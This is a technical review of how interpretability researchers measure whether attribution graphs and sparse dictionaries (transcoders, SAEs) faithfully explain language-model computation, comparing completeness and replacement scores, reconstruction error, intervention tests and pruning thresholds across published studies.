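In the small graph, D is 2.1 and completeness is 1 − 0.5/2.1, or 0.76, as before. The relation also gives D from two published scores, assuming both describe the same graph. For the "telephone" prompt, D is about 2.0 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 with the per-layer ones. If the per-layer traces had been as short as the cross-layer ones, their replacement score would have been about 0.57 instead of 0.37, so path length accounts for most of the gap between the two kinds of transcoder.

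The same calculation suggests that Ameisen and colleagues excluded nodes without inputs when they computed completeness. Including those nodes would replace D with D + 1 in the formula. The published cross-layer scores would then give an average trace of 0.95 steps, but every trace has at least one step.

A high completeness score can therefore come from long paths as well as small residuals. If half the influence on the output starts at error nodes, completeness is 0.76 when the average trace has 2.1 steps and 0.90 when it has five. Ameisen and colleagues say completeness gives more "partial credit" than the replacement score. Completeness measures how often a researcher can trace influence back one more step without hitting an error node, while the replacement score measures how often they can trace it all the way to the prompt.

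### Do shorter paths mean a better explanation?

Per-layer transcoders often produce chains of near-identical features. On the capital cities prompt, the per-layer transcoder graph had a seven-step path made entirely of "Copenhagen" features. Ameisen and colleagues think such chains arise because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model must keep amplifying old information to keep it readable. Each step adds another error node and another point where the trace can stop. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with one early feature that writes to all later layers.

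The cross-layer graph skips steps, which makes it easier to read, but some of those steps may be real. In the per-layer graph, the "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and they then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the mechanism even though it has the higher replacement score.

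*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how far cross-layer transcoders can rely on early features. In the paper, a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base could distribute 360 active features per token freely across the model's 36 layers. On average it used 13.8 in layer 3 and 0.9 in the last layer, whose output earlier features had already partly reconstructed. This allocation may describe the MLP outputs efficiently, but it doesn't show that the original model computes them so early. The replacement score therefore can't show whether a short path is faithful to the model or is a shortcut that exists only in the transcoder.

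### The obfuscated malware request

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for an office macro that would search for passwords and steal them. The request was written in mixed case with some letters changed. A researcher could trace the refusal back to features at the tokens where the assistant's reply begins, but the trace ended at error nodes before it reached the scrambled words.

At least two explanations fit this graph. The model may have decoded the scrambled words and detected a request for malware. Or the strange spelling itself may have triggered the refusal, in which case the model might also refuse a harmless request written the same way. The information that would distinguish these explanations is in the residual. Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised that the transcoder did badly, because the prompt was very unlike ordinary text.

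A graph like this could still have a fairly high completeness score. Suppose the logit for the first word of a refusal takes all its input from one feature, that feature takes all its input from a second, and the second takes all its input from a third. The third takes 0.9 of its input from error nodes on the scrambled words and 0.1 from input tokens, so the replacement score is 0.1. Every trace has four steps, so completeness is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1)/4, or about 0.78, the same as in the per-layer "telephone" graph.

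The replacement score is therefore more relevant than the completeness score to a claim about what in the prompt triggered a behaviour. Listing the error share of each node on the claimed path also helps, because an average over the whole graph can hide a node whose inputs are nearly all unexplained.

### Many features against one error node

Taking absolute values adds up the sizes of positive and negative effects, even when the effects cancel. Suppose a node receives +5 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node. The features' share is 9/10, although their net contribution is only +1, the same as the error node's. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would make the share 5/6.

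The scores tend to favour features. An error node carries the whole residual at one layer and position as a single vector, so opposing effects within it cancel before the absolute value is taken, while features are counted separately. A dictionary that describes an activation with many partly opposing features can therefore score higher than one that describes it equally well with few. The scores can also be too low, because two error nodes whose effects on the logit cancel exactly still count as two influences.

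Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the active features in a cross-layer transcoder, all with 32,768 features per layer. They averaged the scores over 100 prompts where the model predicted the right next token, the token was rare and had not already appeared, and the prediction was not too confident.

| How the transcoder chooses active features | Active features per token | FVU | Completeness score | Replacement score |
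| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 360 strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| The 10 strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Thresholds estimated after training | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Thresholds learned during training (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |

The JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction but came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives the graph more feature paths for influence. So some of its advantage may come from counting more features rather than explaining more of the output. The transcoder that chose freely across layers did best on both scores with fewer active features, which supports their view that better reconstruction also helps.

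The two transcoders with 360 active features differed by only 0.6 percentage points in FVU but by four points in replacement score. The better one improved most in the early layers and the hardest middle layers, but reconstructed the last nine layers worse. Averaging FVU over layers weights them all equally, while a graph weights each residual by its influence on the output.

Comparing these scores with those of the "telephone" graph also shows why completeness is hard to compare between models. The best Qwen3 transcoder had almost the same replacement score as the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues (0.62 and 0.61), but a higher completeness score (0.90 and 0.80). According to the relation between the scores, the Qwen3 transcoder's average trace had about 3.9 steps, or 2.9 if nodes without inputs counted as complete. Its higher completeness therefore doesn't mean that error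 nodes had less influence on the output. Pruning also affects comparisons, because pruned nodes count as error nodes.

### Features that explain little

Both scores count a step as explained if it leads to any feature, whether or not anyone understands that feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* builds attribution graphs from the neurons of the original MLPs. If the graph includes all the neurons, nothing is missing and the replacement score is 1.0. But individual neurons are often hard to interpret. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A replacement score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features and evidence that people can interpret them.

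In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a trace that ran through features without explaining anything. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to build graphs for a 14-turn conversation from an existing chat dataset. In the conversation, the assistant first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. With an ordinary SAE, tracing back from the repetition led to features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which had no sensible connection to the repetition. With an SAE trained on the average activation over each turn, the trace led through a feature for jailbreak prompts to earlier features about nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers. Steps through the "JSON" feature would count as much towards the completeness and replacement scores as steps through the jailbreak feature.

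*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* applies a stricter rule that counts only features in a labelled group, so influence through an unlabelled feature counts as unexplained. This measures how much of the graph the researcher has interpreted, but the result depends on how good the labels are.

### Causes that the graph leaves out

Earlier features may have produced part of a residual, but the graph treats each residual as if nothing in the network had caused it, because error nodes have no incoming edges. Suppose F1 in the small graph were responsible for half of the residual that feeds F2. That half carries an influence of 0.15, so the share traceable to the token would be 0.65 instead of 0.5, and the replacement score would overstate how much of the output has an unknown origin. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of a residual from earlier reconstructions,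 which suggests that the correction is usually small, at least for linear effects.

Inactive features can also be part of the explanation, but an attribution graph shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a prompt contains a familiar name. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they have no nodes and no effect on either score. The graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still omit the reason the model answered. They found these features by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. This works if a researcher already suspects that suppression matters, but finding an unsuspected inactive feature among millions is much harder.

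### Frozen attention

Both scores also leave out how attention patterns form. The graph's edges include the information that attention heads moved between token positions, but because the patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. This gap isn't part of the MLP residual, so it doesn't appear in the error nodes.

For some prompts, choosing where to attend is most of the computation. Given a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally and then another that ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. Even if these edges supplied all of the logit's input, they would show only that the model copied the name, not why it copied that one. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the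 letter "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to fill this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head scores each pair of positions, and the scores determine how much one position attends to another. The score is x_q·W·x_k, where x_q is the residual stream at the attending position, x_k is the residual stream at the position it might attend to, and W is a matrix specific to the head. Kamath and colleagues write each activation as a sum of SAE features, a constant and a residual, then multiply out the product. Each term that pairs two features shows how much that pair raised or lowered the score. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge,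 to see which attention patterns matter for a given path.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt and uncle features on "Sally" only when computing these heads' attention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to do this for 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated for the change. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B.

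An attention score depends on the activations at two positions, so the residual enters it twice. If features supply 90% of the relevant part of both activations, pairs of features account for only 81% of the score, ignoring the constants. The other 19% involves at least one residual. A head also divides its attention between all available positions, so explaining why it attends to one requires looking at what lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues still do this by hand.

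To add attention to the graph, Kamath and colleagues considered combining transcoders with dictionaries for the attention layers, but found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. They instead used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. This reduced the errors, but it made edges that pass through an MLP linear approximations, whereas transcoders make them exact for the prompt. A better score for such a graph might therefore partly reflect less accurate edges.

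## Which measures track whether a circuit claim can be trusted?

A circuit claim is trustworthy if a researcher can use it to predict the effects of changes to the original network. Reconstruction error, splicing tests and graph scores measure how much of the network's activity a dictionary captures, so they help to judge a circuit only if circuits with better scores also give better predictions.

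The direct test of a measure is to score a set of circuits with it and compare each score with how well that circuit predicted the effects of interventions on the network. Other evidence is indirect. A dictionary may recover known features from artificial data, or its features may be useful to a classifier, but neither result shows that circuits built from it predict the effects of interventions correctly.

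### Predictions from a single circuit

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The attribution graph has separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. If the model works this way, disrupting the last-digit path should change the last digit but not the tens digit.

Researchers set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their usual values. The later features on the last-digit path weakened, the path for the approximate size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 plus 9. Doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The predicted digit changed both times, but its new value was as expected only once.

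The strength of the edit matters because the reconstruction residual can carry part of the signal, and editing the features leaves that part in place. Suppose the network represents "ends in 6" with a strength of 5, with 3 in the features and 2 in the residual. Setting the features to zero leaves a signal of 2, which may be enough for the model to behave as before. Setting them to −3 leaves a signal of −1. A strong edit can therefore confirm that a path exists even when the dictionary misses much of the signal, but it doesn't show how much was missing.

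Researchers also choose where to make the edit. In a similar experiment on acronyms, Ameisen and colleagues chose for each group of features the range of layers that suppressed the output most. This choice makes a real effect easier to see, but it also makes the size of the effect weak evidence for the circuit.

Some predictions from edge weights are almost certain to succeed. Edge weights assume fixed attention patterns and normalisation. These interventions keep the attention patterns fixed, and within the edited layers the MLP outputs change only by the edit itself. If the target feature comes straight after those layers, the result can differ from the edge weight only if normalisation changes. Longer paths are a better test because other features have to respond along the way.

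### Does influence predict the effect of ablation?

Attribution graphs also give numerical predictions, since the influence matrix adds up the strengths of all paths from one node to another. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the influence between pairs of features, then ablated the first feature of each pair in the original network and measured the relative change in the second. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical, was 0.72. In a separate test, influence was a significantly better predictor of how much an ablation would change the model's output than direct edges or the size of the feature's activation.

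These results indirectly support the completeness and replacement scores, which are computed from the same matrix. If a feature takes 90% of its input from error nodes, ablating any one of its other sources should make little relative difference. The correlation suggests that the input shares in a graph roughly reflect how much each source influences a feature.

But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of effects. If every ablation had a tenth of the effect expected from the influence, the correlation would still be 1. Influence also doesn't account for signs, so a feature can have a high influence on another even when its effects cancel out and ablating the first feature may change nothing.

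The test also compares strong connections with weak ones, rather than comparing graphs with high and low replacement scores. A graph with a score of 0.4 might rank its features as accurately as one with a score of 0.8.

### Perturbing the replacement model and the original

The local replacement model matches the original network exactly on the prompt it was built for, but only until someone changes a feature. Mechanistic faithfulness measures how closely the effects of the same change match in the two models. Ameisen and colleagues compared these effects one layer after the change and found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

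The two figures are related. If c is the cosine similarity and the predicted effect is r times as long as the true one, then

normalised squared error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8, the error is at least 0.36, with the minimum at r = 0.8. An error of 0.4 means the predicted effect is either as long as the true one or 0.6 times as long. Most of the error one layer later is therefore in direction. The published figures are rounded averages, so this is only a rough guide.

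The discrepancies compound over later layers. The predicted direction of the effect gets gradually less accurate, while its predicted size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation causes the errors in size. An edit that makes the residual stream longer also increases the normalisation divisor in the original network, but the local replacement model keeps the old divisor. For example, if an edit adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a residual stream of length 10, the new length is 14.1, so the local replacement model overstates the next layer's input by a factor of 1.41. If this happened at each of ten layers, the factor would be 32.

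Predictions about which features will respond within a layer or two are therefore much more reliable than predictions about how strongly the output will change many layers later. Fixed normalisation would make the later predictions less reliable even if the transcoder had no reconstruction error.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes tests the other measures more directly. In the 18-layer model, larger cross-layer transcoders had lower reconstruction error at about the same sparsity, matched the original model's top token more often, and produced graphs with higher completeness and replacement scores. But as dictionaries grew, the direction of perturbation effects seemed to become slightly less faithful, and the errors in their magnitude got worse. Choosing among these dictionaries by any of the usual measures would therefore have favoured those that were slightly worse at predicting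 perturbations. Because the change in direction was small, the safest conclusion is that better reconstruction did not improve these predictions.

A transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output accurately and still respond wrongly to a perturbation, because reconstruction error compares values while a perturbation tests how those values change. Suppose an MLP's output equals its input x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a transcoder approximates it by a staircase with 100 equal steps. The transcoder's output is never wrong by more than 0.005, and its FVU is 0.01%. But if x rises by 0.002, the MLP's output also rises by 0.002, while the transcoder's output usually stays the same and about a fifth of the time jumps by 0.01, five times too much.

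Real transcoder features switch on and off abruptly, though they are not flat between jumps. Li found that such switching could make predictions worse than assuming no change. One guess is that a larger dictionary may contain more specialised features that switch more often, which would fit the slight decline in faithfulness.

### Perfect scores with a missing step

A cross-layer transcoder can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still leave out a step of the computation. This can happen, for example, in a small network that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and has to detect whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d.

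The network does this with two MLPs. The first has four neurons, one for each way that either pair can differ. The neuron for a = 1 and b = −1, for example, computes a − b − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The second MLP has a single neuron that adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

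A cross-layer transcoder can replace all this with a lookup table. Twelve of the 16 possible inputs have at least one pair that differs, and the transcoder can have one first-layer feature for each of them. The feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) computes a − b + c − d − 3, with negative results set to zero. The result is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. Because cross-layer features can write to later layers, each feature can supply the correct output of both MLPs, so the transcoder needs no second-layer features.

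The residual is zero on every input, so FVU and downstream KL are zero, and the completeness and replacement scores are 1. But the graph shows the final answer coming directly from the inputs, while the original network calculates it from the first MLP's output. Intervening on the first MLP reveals the mistake. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting that MLP's signal for the first pair to zero changes the original network's answer from 1 to 0. In the transcoder's version, the answer stays at 1 because nothing depends on that signal.

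Training may favour the lookup table because it is sparser. It averages 0.75 active features over the 16 inputs, while a transcoder that copied the five neurons would average 1.25. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is also lower for one feature that writes to many layers than for separate features that each write to one, because it depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joint length of 3, while nine separate features have a total length of 9. The lower penalty is intended for signals that several layers merely repeat or amplify, but it also applies to signals that a later layer computes from an earlier one.

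Researchers disagree about how much such a shortcut matters. Some would object only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, as it does in this example, where the original network outputs 1 for the input (2, −1, 1, 1) and the lookup table outputs 0. Others consider the shortcut a mistake even if every prediction is correct, because different procedures can give the same outputs, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The second view is right if the aim is to predict the effects of interventions, since changing an intermediate result affects the two procedures differently.

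A transcoder is unlikely to replace all of a language model's computation with a lookup table, because the model has far too many possible inputs. Even 20 binary inputs have over a million combinations. But a transcoder could still skip a step for common phrases or memorised text. Training a separate transcoder at each layer reduces this risk without removing it. In the small network, the residual stream still carries a, b, c and d to the second layer, so a feature there could read them directly without using the first MLP's output.

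### Graph scores and edge tests on the same conversations

Der and colleagues measured both graph scores and intervention results for three kinds of SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: an ordinary per-token SAE, the turn-averaged SAE from their 14-turn example, and a nested SAE that combines the two. They trained the nested SAE so that half of its features reconstruct the turn average by themselves and all the features together reconstruct each token.

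The nested SAE had a slightly higher error per token than the ordinary one (0.167 compared with 0.162), but its graphs had the highest completeness and replacement scores. The turn-averaged SAE's graphs had the lowest scores. The errors are relative to the activations' mean squared length, so they are not FVUs. They also seem to come from SAEs for layer 19, while the graphs use separately trained SAEs for layers 6, 11, 16 and 21. The finding that the SAE with the higher error had better graph scores is therefore only suggestive.

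To test the edges, Der and colleagues took 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and selected the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. This gave 36,000 interventions across the three SAEs. For each edge, they added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature's input. The change had the correct sign for nearly every edge.

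The per-token SAE had the highest Spearman correlation between edge weights and measured effects. The nested SAE had the highest Pearson correlation, which takes into account the sizes of effects as well as their order. The turn-averaged SAE did worst on both. The SAE with the lowest graph scores therefore had the least accurate edges, but the order of the other two depended on which correlation was used. With only three SAEs, this is weak evidence that graph scores track edge accuracy.

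As conversations got longer, however, both graph scores rose while the correlations fell. Someone who used the scores to decide which graphs to trust would have favored those from longer conversations, where the edge weights were less accurate.

Der and colleagues attribute the falling correlations to nonlinear effects, which build up over longer sequences and are left out of a linear estimate. The test itself may also contribute to the fall. An edge weight depends on the source feature's activation and is averaged over the tokens in that feature's conversation turn, whereas the test adds the same amount of every feature at every token. Suppose one unit of feature A raises the target by 2, one unit of feature B raises it by 1, and their activations are 1 and 4. The edge weights are 2 and 4, but the test gives 2 and 1, reversing the order even though both weights are exactly right. Longer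 conversations have more turns of different lengths, which could make this mismatch worse.

Another experiment used a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions that each called for a particular paragraph. For all three SAEs, the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was higher with each of these questions than with a neutral one. The SAEs did about equally well despite their different graph scores. But the increases were only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and the test assumes that the model used the relevant paragraph.

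Der and colleagues report averages for each SAE and conversation length, so their results do not show whether a high-scoring graph is more reliable than a low-scoring one for the same SAE. A researcher could test this by comparing scores with intervention results prompt by prompt, using one dictionary and one pruning rule. The pruning rule matters because it can change the score. For one acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph from 236 nodes to 27. Pruning did not change the network or its features, so editing any of those features would have had the same effect as before.

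### Using a graph to choose what to edit

A graph may help find the right features to edit even if it predicts the size of their effects badly. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested this in *DifFRACT* on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images by removing noise in a few steps. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one step. As in the language model graphs, error nodes make the contributions add up to that input however large the residuals are, so only edits can test the graph.

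Annotators judged the edits by comparing pairs of images generated from the same random seed, one with an intervention and one without, and did not know which was which. One experiment tried to correct a colour prior, the model's tendency to draw an object in its usual colour even when the prompt asks for another. Editing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than editing the target feature alone, with the same budget. It also destroyed the object less often than editing features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target.

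The comparison with features that were active together is the most useful part of this experiment, because a researcher who mistook a shared cause for a direct effect (the omitted-variable problem) would pick those features. The graph seems to have helped avoid this mistake. The colour result also held in the related model FLUX.1[dev] and pointed in the same direction in SD3.5-medium, although only another AI model judged the results for those two.

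The experiment tests the advantage of using a graph rather than the effect of its error nodes. To learn how much residual is too much, one would have to compare graphs with large and small errors. There are also several reasons why an edit might succeed or fail regardless of the graph's accuracy:

- The graphs cover the first 16 blocks of the model, but the effect on the image also depends on the remaining 41.
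- To edit a feature, Mazur and colleagues compute the output of its MLP with the transcoder. This appears to remove the MLP's residual as well, so some of the change may come from the missing residual.
- They built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They did not select graphs for successful interventions, but the results may still be better than for a typical graph.

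### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can give correct predictions for one prompt and still describe the task poorly, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also tests consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts appear in it across prompts, and specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

The main experiments use six tasks and no dictionaries. Across five models, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific but inconsistent. An additional experiment on Gemma-2-2B included circuits made of SAE features:

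| Parts of the circuit | Share of each prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of prompts | Extra harm from ablating the task's own circuit (% of original accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3 |

Reconstruction error cannot be the main reason for the inconsistency, since neuron circuits have no reconstruction error and were less consistent than feature circuits. On three of the tasks, circuits from SAEs with four times as many features were no more consistent, although larger SAEs usually reconstruct better. The feature circuits did have the practical advantage of containing about a tenth as many parts as the neuron circuits.

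For the feature circuits, the researcher ablates features while holding the residual at each layer to its value on the unmodified prompt. This residual is large at some layers, with the unexplained share of the variance ranging from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. Fixing the residual can preserve information that an earlier ablation would have removed, so the features may seem less important than they are. It can also block an effect that would normally pass through a later residual, as in Li's experiments.

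Even so, ablating feature circuits did considerable damage. On four of the tasks, the drop in accuracy exceeded the drop from ablating random features by 57–75% of the original accuracy. For neuron circuits, the difference was 61–103%. Information preserved in the residual might explain why ablating feature circuits did slightly less damage, but the two kinds of circuit differ in too many other ways to be sure.

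The name-completion task shows why circuits for single prompts and circuits for whole tasks need separate tests. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the most important tenth of the features for each individual prompt lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The recurring features probably represented the sentence template, while the features that selected the name varied from prompt to prompt. A researcher who kept only the features shared by 20 accurate single-prompt circuits could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the task.

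The method used to find a circuit can affect which parts are selected more than the task does. Two attribution methods applied to the same task found circuits of heads and MLPs that shared only 23% of the parts selected by either method. The circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks shared 56%. Measuring reconstruction error could not reveal this problem, because these circuits contain no dictionary.

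### What each measure can show

Other evidence also gives little reason to treat reconstruction as a substitute for intervention. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, cites SAEBench results from more than 200 SAEs and eight kinds of test, in which better scores on proxy measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. These tests assess dictionaries rather than circuits, so they are indirect evidence. Bal's own test on artificial data is a little closer to circuit work. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features that matched a true feature's direction never became active when that true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect, compared with two such features in a well-trained SAE.

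The evidence is strongest for measures that involve intervening on the features. Reconstruction error and the graph scores help locate where a circuit is incomplete, but none of these results supports using them alone to decide whether the circuit's predictions will hold.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses | Evidence linking it to intervention results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FVU | Large residuals and failed training | Which parts of the residual matter, and how the dictionary responds to changes | Error fell in larger dictionaries, but perturbation effects became slightly less faithful (Ameisen and colleagues) |
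| Loss recovered and downstream KL | Damage to the output when the residual is missing | A different route to the same output | Indirect: agreement on the top token rose with dictionary size, while faithfulness did not (Ameisen and colleagues) |
| Circuit faithfulness without error nodes | Whether the features can do the task alone | Whether the residual carried information or only kept activations normal | It is an intervention on the residual, so it does not test the predicted effects of individual features |
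| Graph completeness score | How often a backward trace stops at an error node | Skipped steps, attention patterns and missing inactive features | Mixed: scores rose with conversation length while edge accuracy fell (Der and colleagues) |
| Graph replacement score | How much influence can be traced back to the prompt | The same omissions as completeness | Mixed, for the same reason; the SAE with the lowest scores also had the least accurate edges (Der and colleagues) |
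| Influence between features | Which features are likely to matter most | The sign and exact size of an effect | Direct: Spearman correlation of 0.72 with ablation effects (Ameisen and colleagues) |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Whether a change has the same effects in both models | Changes that nobody tested | It is itself a comparison of interventions; agreement was reasonable after one layer and worse further on (Ameisen and colleagues) |
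| Consistency | Whether the same parts recur across prompts | Whether those parts matter | Weak: ablating recurring features had no effect on name completion (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) |
| Specificity | Whether ablation harms one task more than others | How the parts work together | It is itself an ablation result, but for a whole circuit rather than its edges (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) |

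## Where have thresholds been set, and on what grounds?

Researchers make several decisions that depend on how much the dictionary misses, and the word "threshold" can refer to any of them:

- the score that a dictionary must reach before anyone uses it
- the point at which a researcher stops pruning a graph
- the score below which they set a prompt's graph aside
- the result that would make them withdraw a claim.

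A reason that justifies one of these values seldom justifies another. For example, a graph small enough to read may leave out much of the computation, and a dictionary good enough for exploring a model may not be good enough to support a particular claim.

### Pruning a graph until someone can read it

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To shrink it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the strongest until they account for about 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the strongest edges up to about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

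For example, suppose three features have influences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another 20 have 0.01 each. The 80% cut-off keeps the first three and removes the other 20, even though their combined influence equals that of the second-strongest feature.

Ameisen and colleagues call their cut-offs arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret. The 80% cut-off is therefore based on how much a person can read, not on how large a residual is acceptable.

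Pruning also lowers the completeness score, because removed nodes count as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one acronym prompt:

| Share of node influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces completeness by about 0.0004 for each node removed. The loss per node is about 0.0016 in the next step and 0.0043 in the last. It rises at every step, so these figures give no clear reason to stop at 0.8. Other prompts could give a different pattern.

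The table also shows that a minimum score could easily mislead. If the minimum completeness were 0.75, this graph would pass with 137 nodes and fail with 55. Completeness is 0.30 below 1 at the default setting and 0.13 below 1 for the largest graph, so more than half of the shortfall at the default setting probably comes from nodes that the researchers removed rather than from the dictionary.

Ablation tests give some support for ranking nodes by influence. Ameisen and colleagues ran these tests on 20 prompts, found a correlation of 0.72 between influence and ablation effect, and plotted the results for three examples. Few pairs of features had a low influence but a large ablation effect, the combination that would make pruning discard something important. But the tests ablated one feature at a time and didn't compare cut-offs. To find out whether 80% is enough, a researcher could ablate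 all the discarded features together at several cut-offs and measure how much the output changes.

### The same defaults in later tools

Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library uses the same values. The PyPI version, which comes from a fork of the original code, defaults to 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. These defaults apply to both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, and to models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The original values were a compromise for reading graphs of two particular models, so there's little reason to expect them to suit all of these transcoders and models equally well.

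The library also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default. With 88 active features per token, as in the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, a prompt would reach this limit after about 85 tokens. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues similarly explore the most influential nodes first and treat the unexplored ones as errors. A score calculated this way can be lower for a long prompt only because the computation stopped early.

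*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* used Neuronpedia to build its graphs and kept the node cut-off of 0.8, but set the edge cut-off to 0.85. That discards 15% of the edge influence instead of 2%, so "pruned at 0.8" doesn't fully describe a graph.

The study then kept only the features it had placed in labelled groups. On five short prompts, including "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", these smaller graphs had an average replacement score of about 0.54 and an average completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the larger graphs they came from. About two-thirds of the influence that was not traced to the prompt in the smaller graphs was already untraced in the larger ones. The rest ran through features without a label.

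This loss is the study's tradeoff for a graph that is easier to interpret, so 0.54 and 0.83 are results, not minimum standards. These scores also can't be used to judge whether the labels make sense. They depend on which features are in the graph, not on how a person grouped them, so grouping the same features by geometric similarity alone barely changed the scores.

### When is a dictionary good enough to use?

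When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, they wrote that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Without one, researchers could hardly have agreed on a minimum quality.

The 2026 surveys recommend reporting several measures, but their recommendations don't include a threshold for any of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend reporting reconstruction, recovery of known features and preservation of the model's behaviour separately. Shi and colleagues ask for a behavioural or graph measure alongside any reconstruction figure.

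Developers still have to decide when a dictionary is good enough. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active features per token in the low hundreds, because early tests suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. A 20% limit on reconstruction error would have ruled out their dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku (21.7%) and the addition circuit for 36+59 built with it, even though most of the interventions on that circuit gave the expected results.

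People can easily start treating figures that describe existing dictionaries as standards. Shi and colleagues, for example, list three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet that each explained at least 65% of the variance. The 65% describes how well these dictionaries did and is not a requirement.

A fixed limit on reconstruction error may also be impossible to meet for some models. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU of SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, which Shi and colleagues give as

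FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of features in the dictionary. With 16,384 features, the curve gives an FVU of 31%, and with about a million it gives 22%. Getting down to 20% would take roughly 16 million features, and no size would reach 15%. These last figures lie far outside the range of the data, and a different kind of dictionary might do better. Still, a rule that demanded 15% could exclude an entire model from study, however useful its circuits might be.

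Requiring minimum scores on several measures creates a different problem, because improving one can make another worse. Shi and colleagues report that, in SAEBench, increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction in every design but also increased absorption in all but one. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature has taken over its role. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", which had its own feature. SAEBench keeps the scores separate because a weighted average would have hidden such trade-offs.

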